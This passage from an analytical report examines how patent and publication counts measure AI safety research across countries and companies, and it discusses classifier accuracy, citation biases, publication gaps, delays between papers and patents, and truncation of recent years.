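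A grant shows that the invention passed examination, but the grant rate also depends on how the office is run. The India Forum reports that India's office granted 103,057 patents in 2023–24 after a special effort to clear its backlog, which produced a same-year grant rate of 111.8%. The next year, when it was short of new examiners, it granted 33,504 and the rate fell to 30.3%. The quality of inventions can't have fallen that much in a year. Quillmark also found that offices don't always agree on the same invention.

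Leaving out pending applications makes the comparison fairer. The Japan Patent Office's 2025 survey divides core AI families into those in force, those pending, and those that have lapsed or been withdrawn. Without the pending ones, 71% of Chinese families are in force, against 66% of American and 47% of Japanese ones. By this measure, Chinese applications look very different from those of India's private universities. However, the lapsed group includes patents that were granted but that the owner later stopped paying for, which counts against countries with older patents. The survey's South Korean figures look wrong, possibly because someone swapped the two for core families. It lists 25,502 core families as pending and 1,763 as in force, but for image processing it lists 1,402 as pending and 15,330 as in force.

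Filing in several countries suggests that the owner expects foreign sales, and it means that examiners with no stake in the home country's targets review the application. But a Swiss company has to file abroad to reach the kind of large market that an American or Chinese company has at home. An American firm that sells a tool for checking compliance with American lending law has little reason to file in Japan, however good the tool is. Owners who run short of money, as Quillmark did, also look less committed by this measure than they are.

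Citations by later patents suggest that an invention mattered to someone else. *Owning the Intelligence* estimates how long AI patents take to receive their first citation, using a method that allows for patents too new to have been cited. About 15% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones.

Most citations to Chinese and American AI patents come from patents of the same country. Chinese patents account for about 91% of the citations to Chinese AI patents, and American patents account for 66% of those to American ones. American disclosure rules also lengthen citation lists, which raises the citation counts of the American patents listed. Excluding domestic citations solves part of this problem.

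| Country | AI patents | Citations from abroad | Foreign citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,371 | 388,655 | 4.8 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 135,272 | 3.7 |
| China | 220,463 | 60,585 | 0.3 |

The American lead over China in patent citations grows when only foreign citations are counted. Japan has a sixth as many patents as China but more than twice as many foreign citations.

Even foreign citations reflect more than quality. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that two countries with a common official language cite each other's AI patents about 56% more than other pairs do, after allowing for distance, wealth, the number of AI patents and the similarity of their technology. A good method for testing neural networks may therefore get fewer citations if its inventors first described it in Chinese or Korean. An examiner may also cite a patent only because it limits what a later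 patent can claim, even if the later inventors had never heard of it.

*Owning the Intelligence* cites a 2021 study in which Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe compared common indicators of patent quality, including citations, renewals and stock market reactions. They found generally poor agreement among the indicators about which patents were good.

Indian law also requires patent owners to report whether they are using their patents commercially. The India Forum reports that the share in use fell to 1.6% in 2024–25. However, the patent office received only 11,056 reports, which would cover 4.8% of the patents in force even if each report concerned a different patent. The low share may therefore be due as much to missing reports as to unused patents.

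## How patent counts compare with publication counts

Engineers who develop a safety method can patent it, publish a paper about it, do both or keep it secret, so comparing patents with papers gives some idea of what each record leaves out. Suppose Quillmark's engineers file their application and then describe the monitoring tool at a conference, with two radiologists from the hospital as co-authors. A count of papers would include the hospital among the organisations working on AI monitoring, but a count of patents would leave it out.

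### How the Research Almanac finds safety papers

The Research Almanac, a free tool from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), has the most detailed count of AI safety papers. ETO also produces the Map of Patents. Like patents, papers have no standard label for AI safety, so ETO wrote a definition and trained a classifier to apply it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. It covers explainability, robustness, unwanted bias, monitoring, testing and verification, and alignment with human intentions. It excludes general improvements in accuracy, as well as AI that solves safety problems outside AI itself, such as detecting network intrusions. A paper on Quillmark's tool would probably count, but one on a collision sensor would not.

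The definition also leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. This affects any comparison with patents, because privacy was by far the largest category in the Chinese figures for April 2022.

To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern AI safety and labelled each one as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing the label, most of them based on particular words, used the rules to label a larger set of AI articles automatically, and trained the classifier on those labels. When tested on hand-labelled articles, about one in four of the articles the classifier accepted did not concern safety (73.1% precision), and it missed about one in five of those that did (79.8% recall).

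Fang and colleagues classified AI patents much more accurately, but safety is a harder category. When other researchers at the Georgetown centre relabelled 256 of the articles, the two labels matched in only 75% of cases, and this disagreement limits how accurate any classifier can be.

### What the Almanac shows for 2019–2024

The Almanac's country shares imply about 56,000 AI safety articles for these six years. The table shows the five leading countries. "Highly cited" means an article was among the 10% most cited for its year.

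| Country | Articles | Growth | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as a share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |

China published 57% as many articles as the United States over the whole period, but the gap was much smaller by the end. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, China published about 2,100 safety articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500.

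Chinese articles are also about as likely as American ones to be highly cited. But among AI patents of all kinds, American ones average about 14 citations and Chinese ones three. So the low citation figures for Chinese patents are not good evidence that Chinese safety research is weak. The paper figures somewhat overstate China's strength, because they cover only articles with English titles or abstracts, and researchers may choose English for their best work.

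India's papers have surged along with its patent applications, which suggests that the growth in applications isn't only due to universities filing for ranking credit. But only 4% of India's articles are highly cited, compared with 10% worldwide. Articles are compared only with others from the same year, so the newness of India's articles can't explain the gap.

Universities dominate the list of organisations by article count. Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, MIT with 452, Stanford with 445 and Berkeley with 412. Google is the top company, in seventh place with 363, and Microsoft is tenth with 326. The previous edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018–2023 and named Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers.

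None of these universities is in PatSnap's ranking of explainable AI (XAI) patent owners, where all nine universities and colleges are Indian.

### Errors and gaps in the paper record

The same correction for search errors applies to papers as to patents. Multiplying 56,000 by the classifier's precision and dividing by its recall gives about 51,000. This assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate across all AI research as it did in ETO's test. It may not, because ETO chose the test articles partly for their likely connection to safety, whereas only about 2% of all AI articles count as safety research.

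Missing affiliations are probably a bigger problem. ETO assigns articles to countries by where their authors work, which its sources often omit. The totals for the ten leading countries add up to 31,796, even with every international article counted more than once. That leaves at least 24,000 articles. Japan is tenth, with 931, so accounting for the rest would take about 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan. More likely, a large share of the articles have no recorded country.

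Comparing editions of the Almanac is risky for the same reason. The first row below comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*.

| Years covered | Safety articles | American share | American articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

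The American share appears to halve in two years, but the method must have changed between the last two editions. They share five of their six years, and the newer one replaces 2018, when the field was small, with 2024, so the American total should have risen. Instead, it fell by about 1,700. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision of the organisation's affiliation data, which may account for much of the fall.

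China's publication total is a minimum, because many Chinese papers appear only in China-based journals that ETO's sources don't cover, and the classifier can't process articles without an English title or abstract. Patent databases don't have this gap, since China's patent office publishes applications whatever language the inventors work in. Comparing English-language papers with worldwide patents will therefore overstate China's tendency to patent rather than publish.

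### What a fair comparison would need

To tell whether a company patents more or less than its research would suggest, an analyst needs patent and publication counts that cover the same subject, years and organisations and use the same counting rule. The Almanac and PatSnap's XAI ranking differ on at least three of these four points.

| | Almanac | PatSnap | A fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety, mostly without privacy | Explainable AI | Explainable AI in both |
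| Years | 2019–2024 | 2017 to mid-2026 | The same years in both |
| Organisations | Names from authors' affiliations | Names from patents, not fully merged | One merged list |
| Counting rule | Full credit to every organisation | Full credit to every applicant | Shared credit in both |

The choice of years alone changes the result a lot. About half of PatSnap's 5,644 patent families (2,816) date from 2019–2024, and hardly any of those belong to the two leading universities.

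Under full credit, a paper with authors from Google, Stanford and MIT counts once for each. This inflates the paper totals more than the patent totals, because papers often have authors from several organisations, while PatSnap found very few joint patents.

The alternative is to divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If Quillmark's two engineers write a paper with two radiologists from a hospital, the company and the hospital each get credit for half a paper. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI both ways, for five companies and six American universities.

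| | Full credit | Divided credit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 795 | 438 | −45% |
| Five companies | 383 | 255 | −33% |

Dividing the credit raises the companies' share of the total from 33% to 37%. The change is modest, but it affects universities more than companies, so it would also alter a comparison between papers and patents.

Even with everything matched, one paper isn't equivalent to one patent family. Shares avoid this problem:

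Relative patenting = (organisation's share of patents ÷ organisation's share of papers)

Suppose a company owns 40 of 2,000 XAI patent families and wrote 200 of 20,000 XAI papers. Its share of the patent families (2%) is twice its share of the papers (1%), so it scores 2.

Nobody seems to have published such scores for AI safety. Safety papers have become easier to count because ETO has released a public dataset made by applying its safety classifier to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Equivalent data for patents is missing. ETO's dataset on private companies has a column for AI safety papers, but none of its patent categories, which range from agriculture to speech processing, is for safety.

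The December 2024 version of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* allows a roughly fair comparison of patent and paper counts for AI as a whole. It merges most subsidiaries with their parent companies, counts patent families rather than documents, and covers ten years of both papers and patents. These are the ten companies with the most AI papers in the dataset.

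| Company | AI papers | AI patent families | Papers per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 11,213 | 4,387 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 4,146 | 2.6 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 9,135 | 0.9 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10,493 | 0.5 |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 4,813 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 2,164 | 2.0 |
| Amazon | 4,026 | 1,988 | 2.0 |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 7,228 | 0.5 |
| Intel | 3,038 | 2,191 | 1.4 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,072 | 2.8 |

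Meta has about six times as many papers per patent family as Tencent. Alphabet has more than twice as many papers as Tencent but fewer than half as many patent families, so their ranking in AI research depends on whether one counts papers or patents. These figures don't cover safety specifically, but if the ratio of papers to patents varies this much between companies in AI overall, there's little reason to expect safety patents to track safety research closely.

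### The leading companies in each record

The Almanac's list of the ten leading companies for AI safety papers can be compared with PatSnap's totals for XAI patent families. A company missing from PatSnap's top 20 has at most 28 patent families under any one name.

| Company | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | XAI patent families |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 28 or fewer |
| Microsoft | 326 | 35 |
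| IBM | 241 | 95 |
| Amazon | 194 | 28 or fewer |
| Tencent | 162 | 28 or fewer |
| Alibaba | 125 | 28 or fewer |
| Meta | 124 | 28 or fewer |
| Bosch | 93 | 32 |
| Nvidia | 83 | 28 or fewer |
| Baidu | 76 | 28 or fewer |

Only Microsoft, IBM and Bosch appear in both lists. They are three of the ten companies in PatSnap's top 20 for patents, which also includes universities, colleges and one individual. The other seven companies are Fujitsu, Ericsson, Siemens, Intel, UMNAI and the two Strong Force companies.

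The two top-ten lists share three companies, which is more than we would expect by chance. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 691 companies in ETO's tracker would have any company in common only about one time in seven. So the two records are related, but the patent list leaves out most of the companies that publish the most safety research, starting with Google. Google has slightly more AI patent families than Microsoft, so a general reluctance to patent can't explain its absence.

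The overlap does not show that patents capture 30% of corporate safety research. Google may own many patents on robustness or bias that a search for XAI would miss. The cut-off also matters, because the table omits a company with 27 families just as it omits one with none. If PatSnap merged the names of Google's subsidiaries and Google's total rose from 27 to 33, the overlap would increase to four without any new inventions.

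The three companies that appear in both lists also rank differently. Microsoft has the most papers and IBM the most patents. Bosch has fewer than a third as many papers as Microsoft but almost as many patent families. Bosch makes car parts and industrial equipment, so its safety research may be closer to products it can sell. But this is only a guess, because the patent totals cover a different subject and different years from the paper totals.

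### The same search in papers and patents

One small study, *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, used the same search terms for papers and patents. It searched the papers of four conferences and the American patent office's search tool for "human-centered AI", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI", and for the same phrases with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. Two of the conferences, AIES and FAccT, deal with the ethics of AI, and the other two, CHI and CSCW, deal with how people use computers. The researchers searched the conferences in May 2023, kept 164 papers and 28 patents, and assigned each document one or more themes.

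| Theme | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 (57%) | 6 (21%) |
| Fairness | 71 (43%) | 11 (39%) |
| Explainability | 41 (25%) | 13 (46%) |
| Human flourishing | 23 (14%) | 4 (14%) |
| Privacy | 19 (12%) | 4 (14%) |
| Security | 10 (6%) | 2 (7%) |

Explainability was almost twice as common among the patents as among the papers. Governance was much less common among the patents, because many governance papers propose guidelines, discuss regulation or criticise how companies develop AI, and none of that is an invention. By contrast, a company can build software that explains a loan decision and claim the method in a patent.

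The numbers are small enough that a few borderline cases could change the results. If both sets were random samples, the 21-point gap in explainability would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Reclassifying three of the 13 explainability patents would cut the gap to 11 points. The 36-point gap in governance is more reliable.

The choice of conferences also affects the result. AIES and FAccT attract people who write about policy. If the researchers had searched machine-learning conferences instead, they would probably have found less on governance and more on explainability, and the papers would have looked more like the patents. They also note that security work may go to specialist conferences. The study's data predate the recent growth in XAI patents, so they are best read as evidence about the field's early years.

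The study gives direct evidence, which doesn't depend on its themes, that the same search words can be much less reliable in patents than in papers. Its first search returned 67 patents, of which only 28 (42%) were relevant. Some of the others simply contained phrases such as "responsible for AI". For papers, 164 of 190 (86%) were relevant, though it helped that the conferences were already close to the subject.

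A breakdown by theme also depends heavily on the search. Privacy accounts for 14% of these patents but 63% of those in the Chinese figures from a year earlier, while explainability accounts for 46% of these patents and interpretability for 10% of the Chinese ones. A search for "responsible AI" can miss privacy patents, because an inventor who protects data with encryption has no particular reason to use that phrase.

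### Papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Patent rankings can miss companies that do well when outsiders assess their safety work directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most advanced AI models, are not in PatSnap's top 20, but they received the highest overall grades in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The grades cover governance and risk assessment as well as technical research, so they don't measure research output alone.

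Papers give a more direct comparison. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched the three companies' websites and a public archive of preprints for papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
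| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Three other topics | 5 |

Mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a model represent, is the topic closest to XAI. Most of the other 61 papers are on subjects that a search for XAI patents wouldn't cover, so PatSnap's ranking would miss the inventions behind them even if the companies had patented every one.

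PatentVest, a patent services firm, concludes in *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) that OpenAI patents its products and not its alignment methods. If so, OpenAI's patents reveal very little about its safety research.

Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition, which includes the safety of AI products already in use, and also counted citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, including Carnegie Mellon, the Almanac's leading organisation. Companies get more citations when other researchers study their models, so the counts don't prove that their research is better. But they make it very hard to argue that these companies are missing from the patent ranking because they do little safety research.

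Patents and papers can give opposite impressions of where AI is being applied. In the same study, only nine of roughly 1,500 generative AI papers from the five companies dealt with medicine, when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Yet healthcare informatics is one of the largest classes in PatSnap's XAI search, with 1,136 records. That figure includes many hospital tools built on older kinds of AI, which a search for generative AI would leave out.

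### Research that neither record contains

Paper counts also have large gaps, and one of the largest is for Anthropic. Its researchers publish much of their work on the company's website. OpenAlex had none of Anthropic's papers when Strauss and colleagues searched it, so they had to collect the papers from the website.

| Source | What it counts | Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* | AI research articles, 2014–2024 | 9 |
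| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers and research posts, January 2020 to March 2025, credit divided by author | 62 |
| GreyB | Patents | 39, of which 30 granted |
| Lumenci | Patents, September 2025 | 61 |

Anthropic appears to have at least four patents for every paper by the first total, but at least as many papers as patents by the second. The first ratio would make it one of the most patent-focused AI companies. An analyst who relied on a catalogue's figure without checking it would badly misjudge how much the company publishes.

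Collecting papers by hand doesn't guarantee that none are missed. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data left out one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their study after an error in their code excluded some relevant papers. Both teams studied only a handful of companies, so a worldwide count is likely to contain many more such mistakes.

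Some research never becomes a paper. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment work that the company otherwise wouldn't have published, including early ideas and notes. A count of papers would normally exclude its posts, although a post can describe an experiment as useful as one in a journal.

Companies also have reasons to keep safety research internal. Delaney and colleagues point out that a method can make a model both safer and more capable, so publishing it may help competitors. Publishing the details of a defence can also help attackers get around it. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Companies probably withhold research on attacks more often than interpretability research, which they can usually publish without much risk.

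A fall in publications is hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's generative AI papers dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the lab had slowed its releases to protect its competitive position, and they note that it had also taken on more product work. The first explanation would mean that the research continued unpublished, and the second that some of it stopped. A count of papers can't distinguish between them, and a count of patents would help only if the lab had patented the work it stopped publishing.

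## How long research takes to appear in patents

Quillmark's American patent cites four research papers. Analysts often treat the years between a paper and the patent that cites it as the time research takes to reach industry. This assumes that the inventors used the paper.

### What a citation records

A citation count gives all four papers equal weight, however they came to be cited. Suppose Quillmark's engineers took a statistical test from one paper and mentioned another to explain why drift matters in hospitals. The company's lawyer added a third to be safe, though neither engineer had read it. The American examiner found the fourth, the conference paper, which the engineers first heard of when their tool was already working.

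US patent applicants must submit the references they know of, which encourages lawyers to add papers because citing too many is far less risky than citing too few. Under the USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* (2017), withholding something important in bad faith can invalidate every claim, and the office advises people to consider submitting documents in close cases.

An asterisk on the front page of a US patent marks a reference that the examiner listed, according to the USPTO's *Advance Notice of Changes to "References Cited" on the Front Page* (2009). But examiners don't relist a paper that the applicant has already cited, so a paper without an asterisk may still have been the main obstacle to the patent. European search reports are more informative because they separate particularly relevant documents from those that only describe the state of the art, as the EPO's *Categories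 of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)* explains.

The letters in which American examiners explain their decisions are a newer source. Higham, Kotula and colleagues (2026) extracted about 850,000 citations from these letters for *A dataset of scientific citations in U.S. patent Office Actions*, including 265,000 to scientific literature. Analysts could use these to identify papers that examiners relied on, like the one on drift.

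*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews with 36 inventors, who rated 44% of their patents' citations to science as important or very important and another 34% as background.

Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, tested the connection on a much larger scale. They used a language model to find the 1,000 earlier papers whose titles and abstracts were most similar to each patent's. Only 13% of 15.9 million citations pointed to one of those papers. In a similar test on patents and papers that describe the same invention, the model found the right paper about three-quarters of the time. So most cited papers are not especially similar to the invention as a whole, although an inventor can borrow a useful test from a paper on a very different subject.

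Citations in American patents were 7 percentage points less likely than those in European patents to point to a similar paper, after adjusting for technology and filing year. Rose and colleagues attribute this to the American disclosure duty, which is plausible. But the gap is 6 points for Canada, which they don't list as having such a duty, and only 3 for Israel, which has one.

Patents also cite papers in their descriptions, and these references are more likely than front-page citations to come from the inventors. *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (Marx and Fuegi, 2020) found that they are also less likely to be copied from other patents, and that searching only the front page underestimates the link between science and invention.

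Even when a patent and a paper describe the same invention, the patent may not cite the paper. Engineers who file before publishing can't cite a paper that doesn't exist yet. Rose and colleagues report that most such pairs don't cite each other. Measuring delays from citations therefore misses much of the fastest route into the patent record, in which researchers patent their own work.

### The Nokia Bell Labs study

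The most relevant study of this delay is by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*. The researchers, at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge, looked for responsible AI papers in American patents and in code repositories, which are online folders where programmers share software. They worked as follows:

1. They collected papers from leading conferences and journals in six areas of computing. To these they added 950 papers from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and 57,754 papers with public code.
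2. They kept papers from 2015 to 2022 and removed surveys, tutorials and benchmarks, which left 174,705.
3. They chose 25 keywords on five topics, partly from the NIST risk management framework. A language model compared the keywords with each abstract, and the researchers kept papers above the 99th percentile for similarity.
4. They removed duplicates and any paper with fewer academic citations than years since publication.
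5. They searched the references of 15 million American patents from 1980 to 2022 for matching titles, then checked the authors' names.
6. They used the website Papers With Code to link papers to repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

The final set has 1,747 papers, or 1% of 174,705. This total seems to follow from the similarity threshold, so it isn't an estimate of how much responsible AI research exists. A threshold at the 95th percentile would have kept about 8,700 papers.

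The set is also a poor match for AI safety technology. The researchers dropped the keywords "safety", "security", "robustness", "reliability" and "validation" because AI papers use these words too loosely, so the set probably misses much of the work on testing and adversarial attacks. They added keywords on energy use and carbon emissions, which concern a different problem.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in patents | Linked to repositories |
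|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| Total | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

The figures above come from the study's table. Some percentages in its text differ slightly. The text gives 7.2% of 111 papers for sustainability and 6.9% of 533 for privacy. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

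Accountability papers seem less likely than privacy papers to end up in patents, perhaps because many are about governance. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. Sustainability has the highest rate, but it would drop to 5.2% if patents cited three fewer of its papers. One prominent paper under that heading, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, is about the cost of maintaining software, so the similarity scores evidently produced some odd matches.

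The 97 papers cited in patents make up 5.6% of the set but have 37% of its academic citations, an average of about 329 each against 33 for the rest. Inventors and examiners may find widely cited papers more easily. Age probably explains part of the gap too, since a paper from 2015 has had seven more years than one from 2022 to collect both academic and patent citations.

The repository figure is harder to interpret. Step 1 added tens of thousands of papers because they had public code, which must have raised the 49%. A repository may also contain only the authors' own code, whereas a patent citation usually comes from someone else.

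Septiandri and colleagues' table implies that 894 of the 1,747 responsible AI papers (51%) reached a patent or a repository, counting the 63 that reached both only once. That is a higher share than for papers on computer vision (16.9%) or language processing (18.7%), yet the researchers describe responsible AI papers as less likely to reach either. They may have compared the patent share alone with figures that cover both patents and repositories.

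Half of the 20 leading institutions are American, with five each in Europe and Asia. But the ranking combines patents with repositories, and the patent counts are very small. Cornell has the most patent-cited papers, with five, and Google has four. Papers cited in patents tended to cite unusual combinations of conferences, except in privacy research.

### Testing the eight-year delay

Septiandri and colleagues variously report the delay between paper and patent as "up to 8 years", "8 years", and more than eight years on average. They could not have observed an average that long, because their earliest papers date from January 2015 and their latest patents from December 2022, which makes the longest possible delay just under eight years. "Up to 8 years" is possible, but it is also the length of the study period.

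The longer figure probably comes from a statistical estimate. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical studies use to estimate survival when some patients leave early. Here, a paper "survives" until a patent first cites it, and papers still uncited when the data end are treated like patients who left early.

Suppose an analyst follows 100 papers. Two get their first patent citation in the first year. Another 20 are so new that the data end before their second year. Of the remaining 78, three get their first citation in the second year.

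Share still uncited = (1 − 2/100) × (1 − 3/78) = 0.98 × 0.962 = 0.942

The estimated share of papers cited within two years is therefore 5.8%. Dividing the five cited papers by 100 gives only 5%, because it counts the 20 newest papers as uncited for two full years. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that they will be cited at the same rate in their second year as the other 78.

The general formula is:

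S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

S(t) is the share of papers still uncited at time t, d is the number first cited at each time, and n is the number still under observation and uncited just before that time.

The method makes good use of incomplete data, but it can't show what happens after the data end. In the example, 94% of papers are still uncited after two years, so the analyst can say only that it takes more than two years for half the papers to get a citation.

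"More than 8 years" may be a lower limit on the median wait for a patent citation rather than an average delay. The study's survival chart has a line at 50%, and only 5.6% of the papers had a patent citation by the end of 2022. If the curves stayed above that line, the result means that fewer than half of the papers would get a citation within eight years. There may be no median wait, because more than half of the papers may never get one.

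The chart shows the estimated share of cited papers rising with time. This is a limited finding, because a paper can't lose its first citation, so the share can't fall.

The estimate also assumes that newer papers will follow the same pattern as older ones. FAccT began in 2018 and fairness papers have multiplied since 2017, so the 2015 papers that determine the end of the curve may be a poor guide to 2022 papers.

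### Evidence from longer records

Older fields give a better measure of this delay. Cao and colleagues examined human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They traced 69,900 citations from American patents to 23,432 papers published at four conferences from 1980 to 2018. On average, the cited papers were 10.5 years old when the patents cited them.

That average gives extra weight to old papers that many patents cite. A 1985 paper on a touch-sensitive tablet has 708 patent citations, and each one counts separately. Measuring from each cited paper to its first patent citation avoids this and gives an average of 7.5 years.

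But the forward measure is too short for a different reason. The data end around 2018, so a paper from 2014 can show a delay of four years but not of ten. When Cao and colleagues considered only papers published before 2000, which had had plenty of time to appear in patents, the average rose to 10.4 years.

They also calculated the age of cited papers for leading conferences in other areas of computing.

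| Field | Papers cited in patents | Average age when cited |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, general | 5% | 17 years |
| Language processing | 11% | 13 years |
| Human–computer interaction | 20% | 10.5 years |
| Computer vision | 25% | 10 years |

The 5% for general AI is close to the Nokia figure, but the periods and selection methods are too different for the similarity to mean much. The 17-year average can't be applied to AI safety because most research in that field is much newer than that. The average age of cited safety papers will probably rise for years because the papers are getting older, even if companies adopt new methods as quickly as before.

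The delay also depends on who cites the paper. In Cao and colleagues' data, papers added by examiners were six years old on average, while those added by applicants were 11.8 years old. The delay stayed below 6.3 years when inventors cited their own research, but had passed 14.6 years for other citations by 2018. This fits Quillmark's case, since engineers already know their own work.

Companies publish relatively few AI papers, but patents cite a comparatively high share of them, according to *From Discovery to Impact*, a University of Passau project on AI publications from 1970 to 2024. In human–computer interaction, patents had cited 35.5% of Microsoft's papers and 25.2% of Carnegie Mellon's. The gap between industry and universities narrows when self-citations are excluded, so part of it comes from companies patenting their own research.

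### Filing, publication and grant

A measured delay may include time the application spent at the patent office. If the conference paper on drift appeared in June 2019, the delay before Quillmark's patent has three possible values.

| End point | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | March 2021 | 1 year 9 months |
| Publication of the application | September 2022 | 3 years 3 months |
| Grant | April 2024 | 4 years 10 months |

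Only the first value measures how long the invention took to follow the paper. The next 18 months are the normal period of secrecy, and the rest is examination. A study of granted patents using data that end in 2022, as the Nokia data do, would miss Quillmark's patent.

Studies aren't always clear about which patent date they use to measure the delay. Cao and colleagues say in one place that their 10.5-year average runs to the patent's issue date and in another that it runs to the filing date. Septiandri and colleagues list a publication date among the patent data they collected but no filing date, so their delays probably include time the patent office spent processing applications. They cite a typical wait of 24 to 30 months from filing to grant. If they measured to the grant date, a company that filed on the day it read a paper would appear to have taken more than two years to use it,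 and papers from 2021 and 2022 would have had almost no chance of being cited.

### False declines in recent years

The same delays can make a stable or growing field appear to shrink. This undercount of recent years, called truncation, occurs because later filings, grants or citations are not yet visible. Suppose inventors file exactly 1,000 applications on AI monitoring every year, and the patent office eventually grants 600 of them. An analyst who searches on 31 December 2026 might find the following:

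| Filing year | Actual applications | Visible applications | Visible grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2022 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Patenting activity has not changed, but applications seem to collapse in 2025 and grants seem to decline from 2022. The apparent decline in grants is more misleading because it is gradual and looks like a real trend.

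Some recent declines are real. If PatSnap dated IBM's explainable AI patent families by first application, the 18-month rule can't explain their drop after 2021, because almost all the families from 2024 would have been public when PatSnap searched in summer 2026.

Citations take even longer to appear. *Scientific literature cited in patents* (2023), a study of Portuguese universities, found fewer patent-cited papers from 2020 onwards and attributed this to the long wait for citations. Cao and colleagues interpret a fall after 2015 in the same way. *Dynamic technology impact analysis* (2024) looked at citations between patents and found that 50.5% of the patents in its sample had no citations after five years, but only 30.4% had none after ten. A five-year count would therefore have missed many patents that were cited later.

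The simplest remedy is to leave out the most recent years, and how many depends on what the analyst is counting. For applications, 18 months is usually enough, plus some time for databases to catch up. For grants, ETO leaves the latest three years out of the grant rates in its Map of Patents. Leaving out three years in the example above would remove the worst of the false decline but not all of it.

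For citations from patents to papers, the cut-off has to be much earlier. *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024), a study of British dementia research, collected papers up to October 2023 but used only those published by 2017 to train and test its model. Even 2017 may be too recent for some fields, since *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) warns that ten years may not be enough to study first citations in patents.

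To measure growth, ETO dates each patent family from its first grant instead of its first application. This makes the growth figures more current, but a surge in grants in 2026 may reflect inventions from 2023.

Analysts who need recent years can estimate what is still missing:

Estimated final total = count so far ÷ share normally visible at that age

In the example, 250 of the 600 eventual grants, or 41.7%, are visible two years after the filing year. Dividing the 250 grants for 2024 by 0.417 gives the correct total of 600. For 2025, only 8.3% are normally visible, so the estimate is fragile. If the office granted 70 applications instead of 50, the estimated total would rise from 600 to 840. The correction also fails when the office changes how fast it processes applications, as India's did when it cleared its backlog in 2023–24.

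A fixed window avoids this guesswork for citations. The analyst counts every paper's citations over the same number of years, for example by comparing 2015 papers' citations up to 2020 with 2018 papers' citations up to 2023. *Classifying Patents Based on their Semantic Content* (2016) uses a five-year limit for citations between patents. A fixed window leaves out slow citations, which matters a great deal if the average first citation takes ten years.

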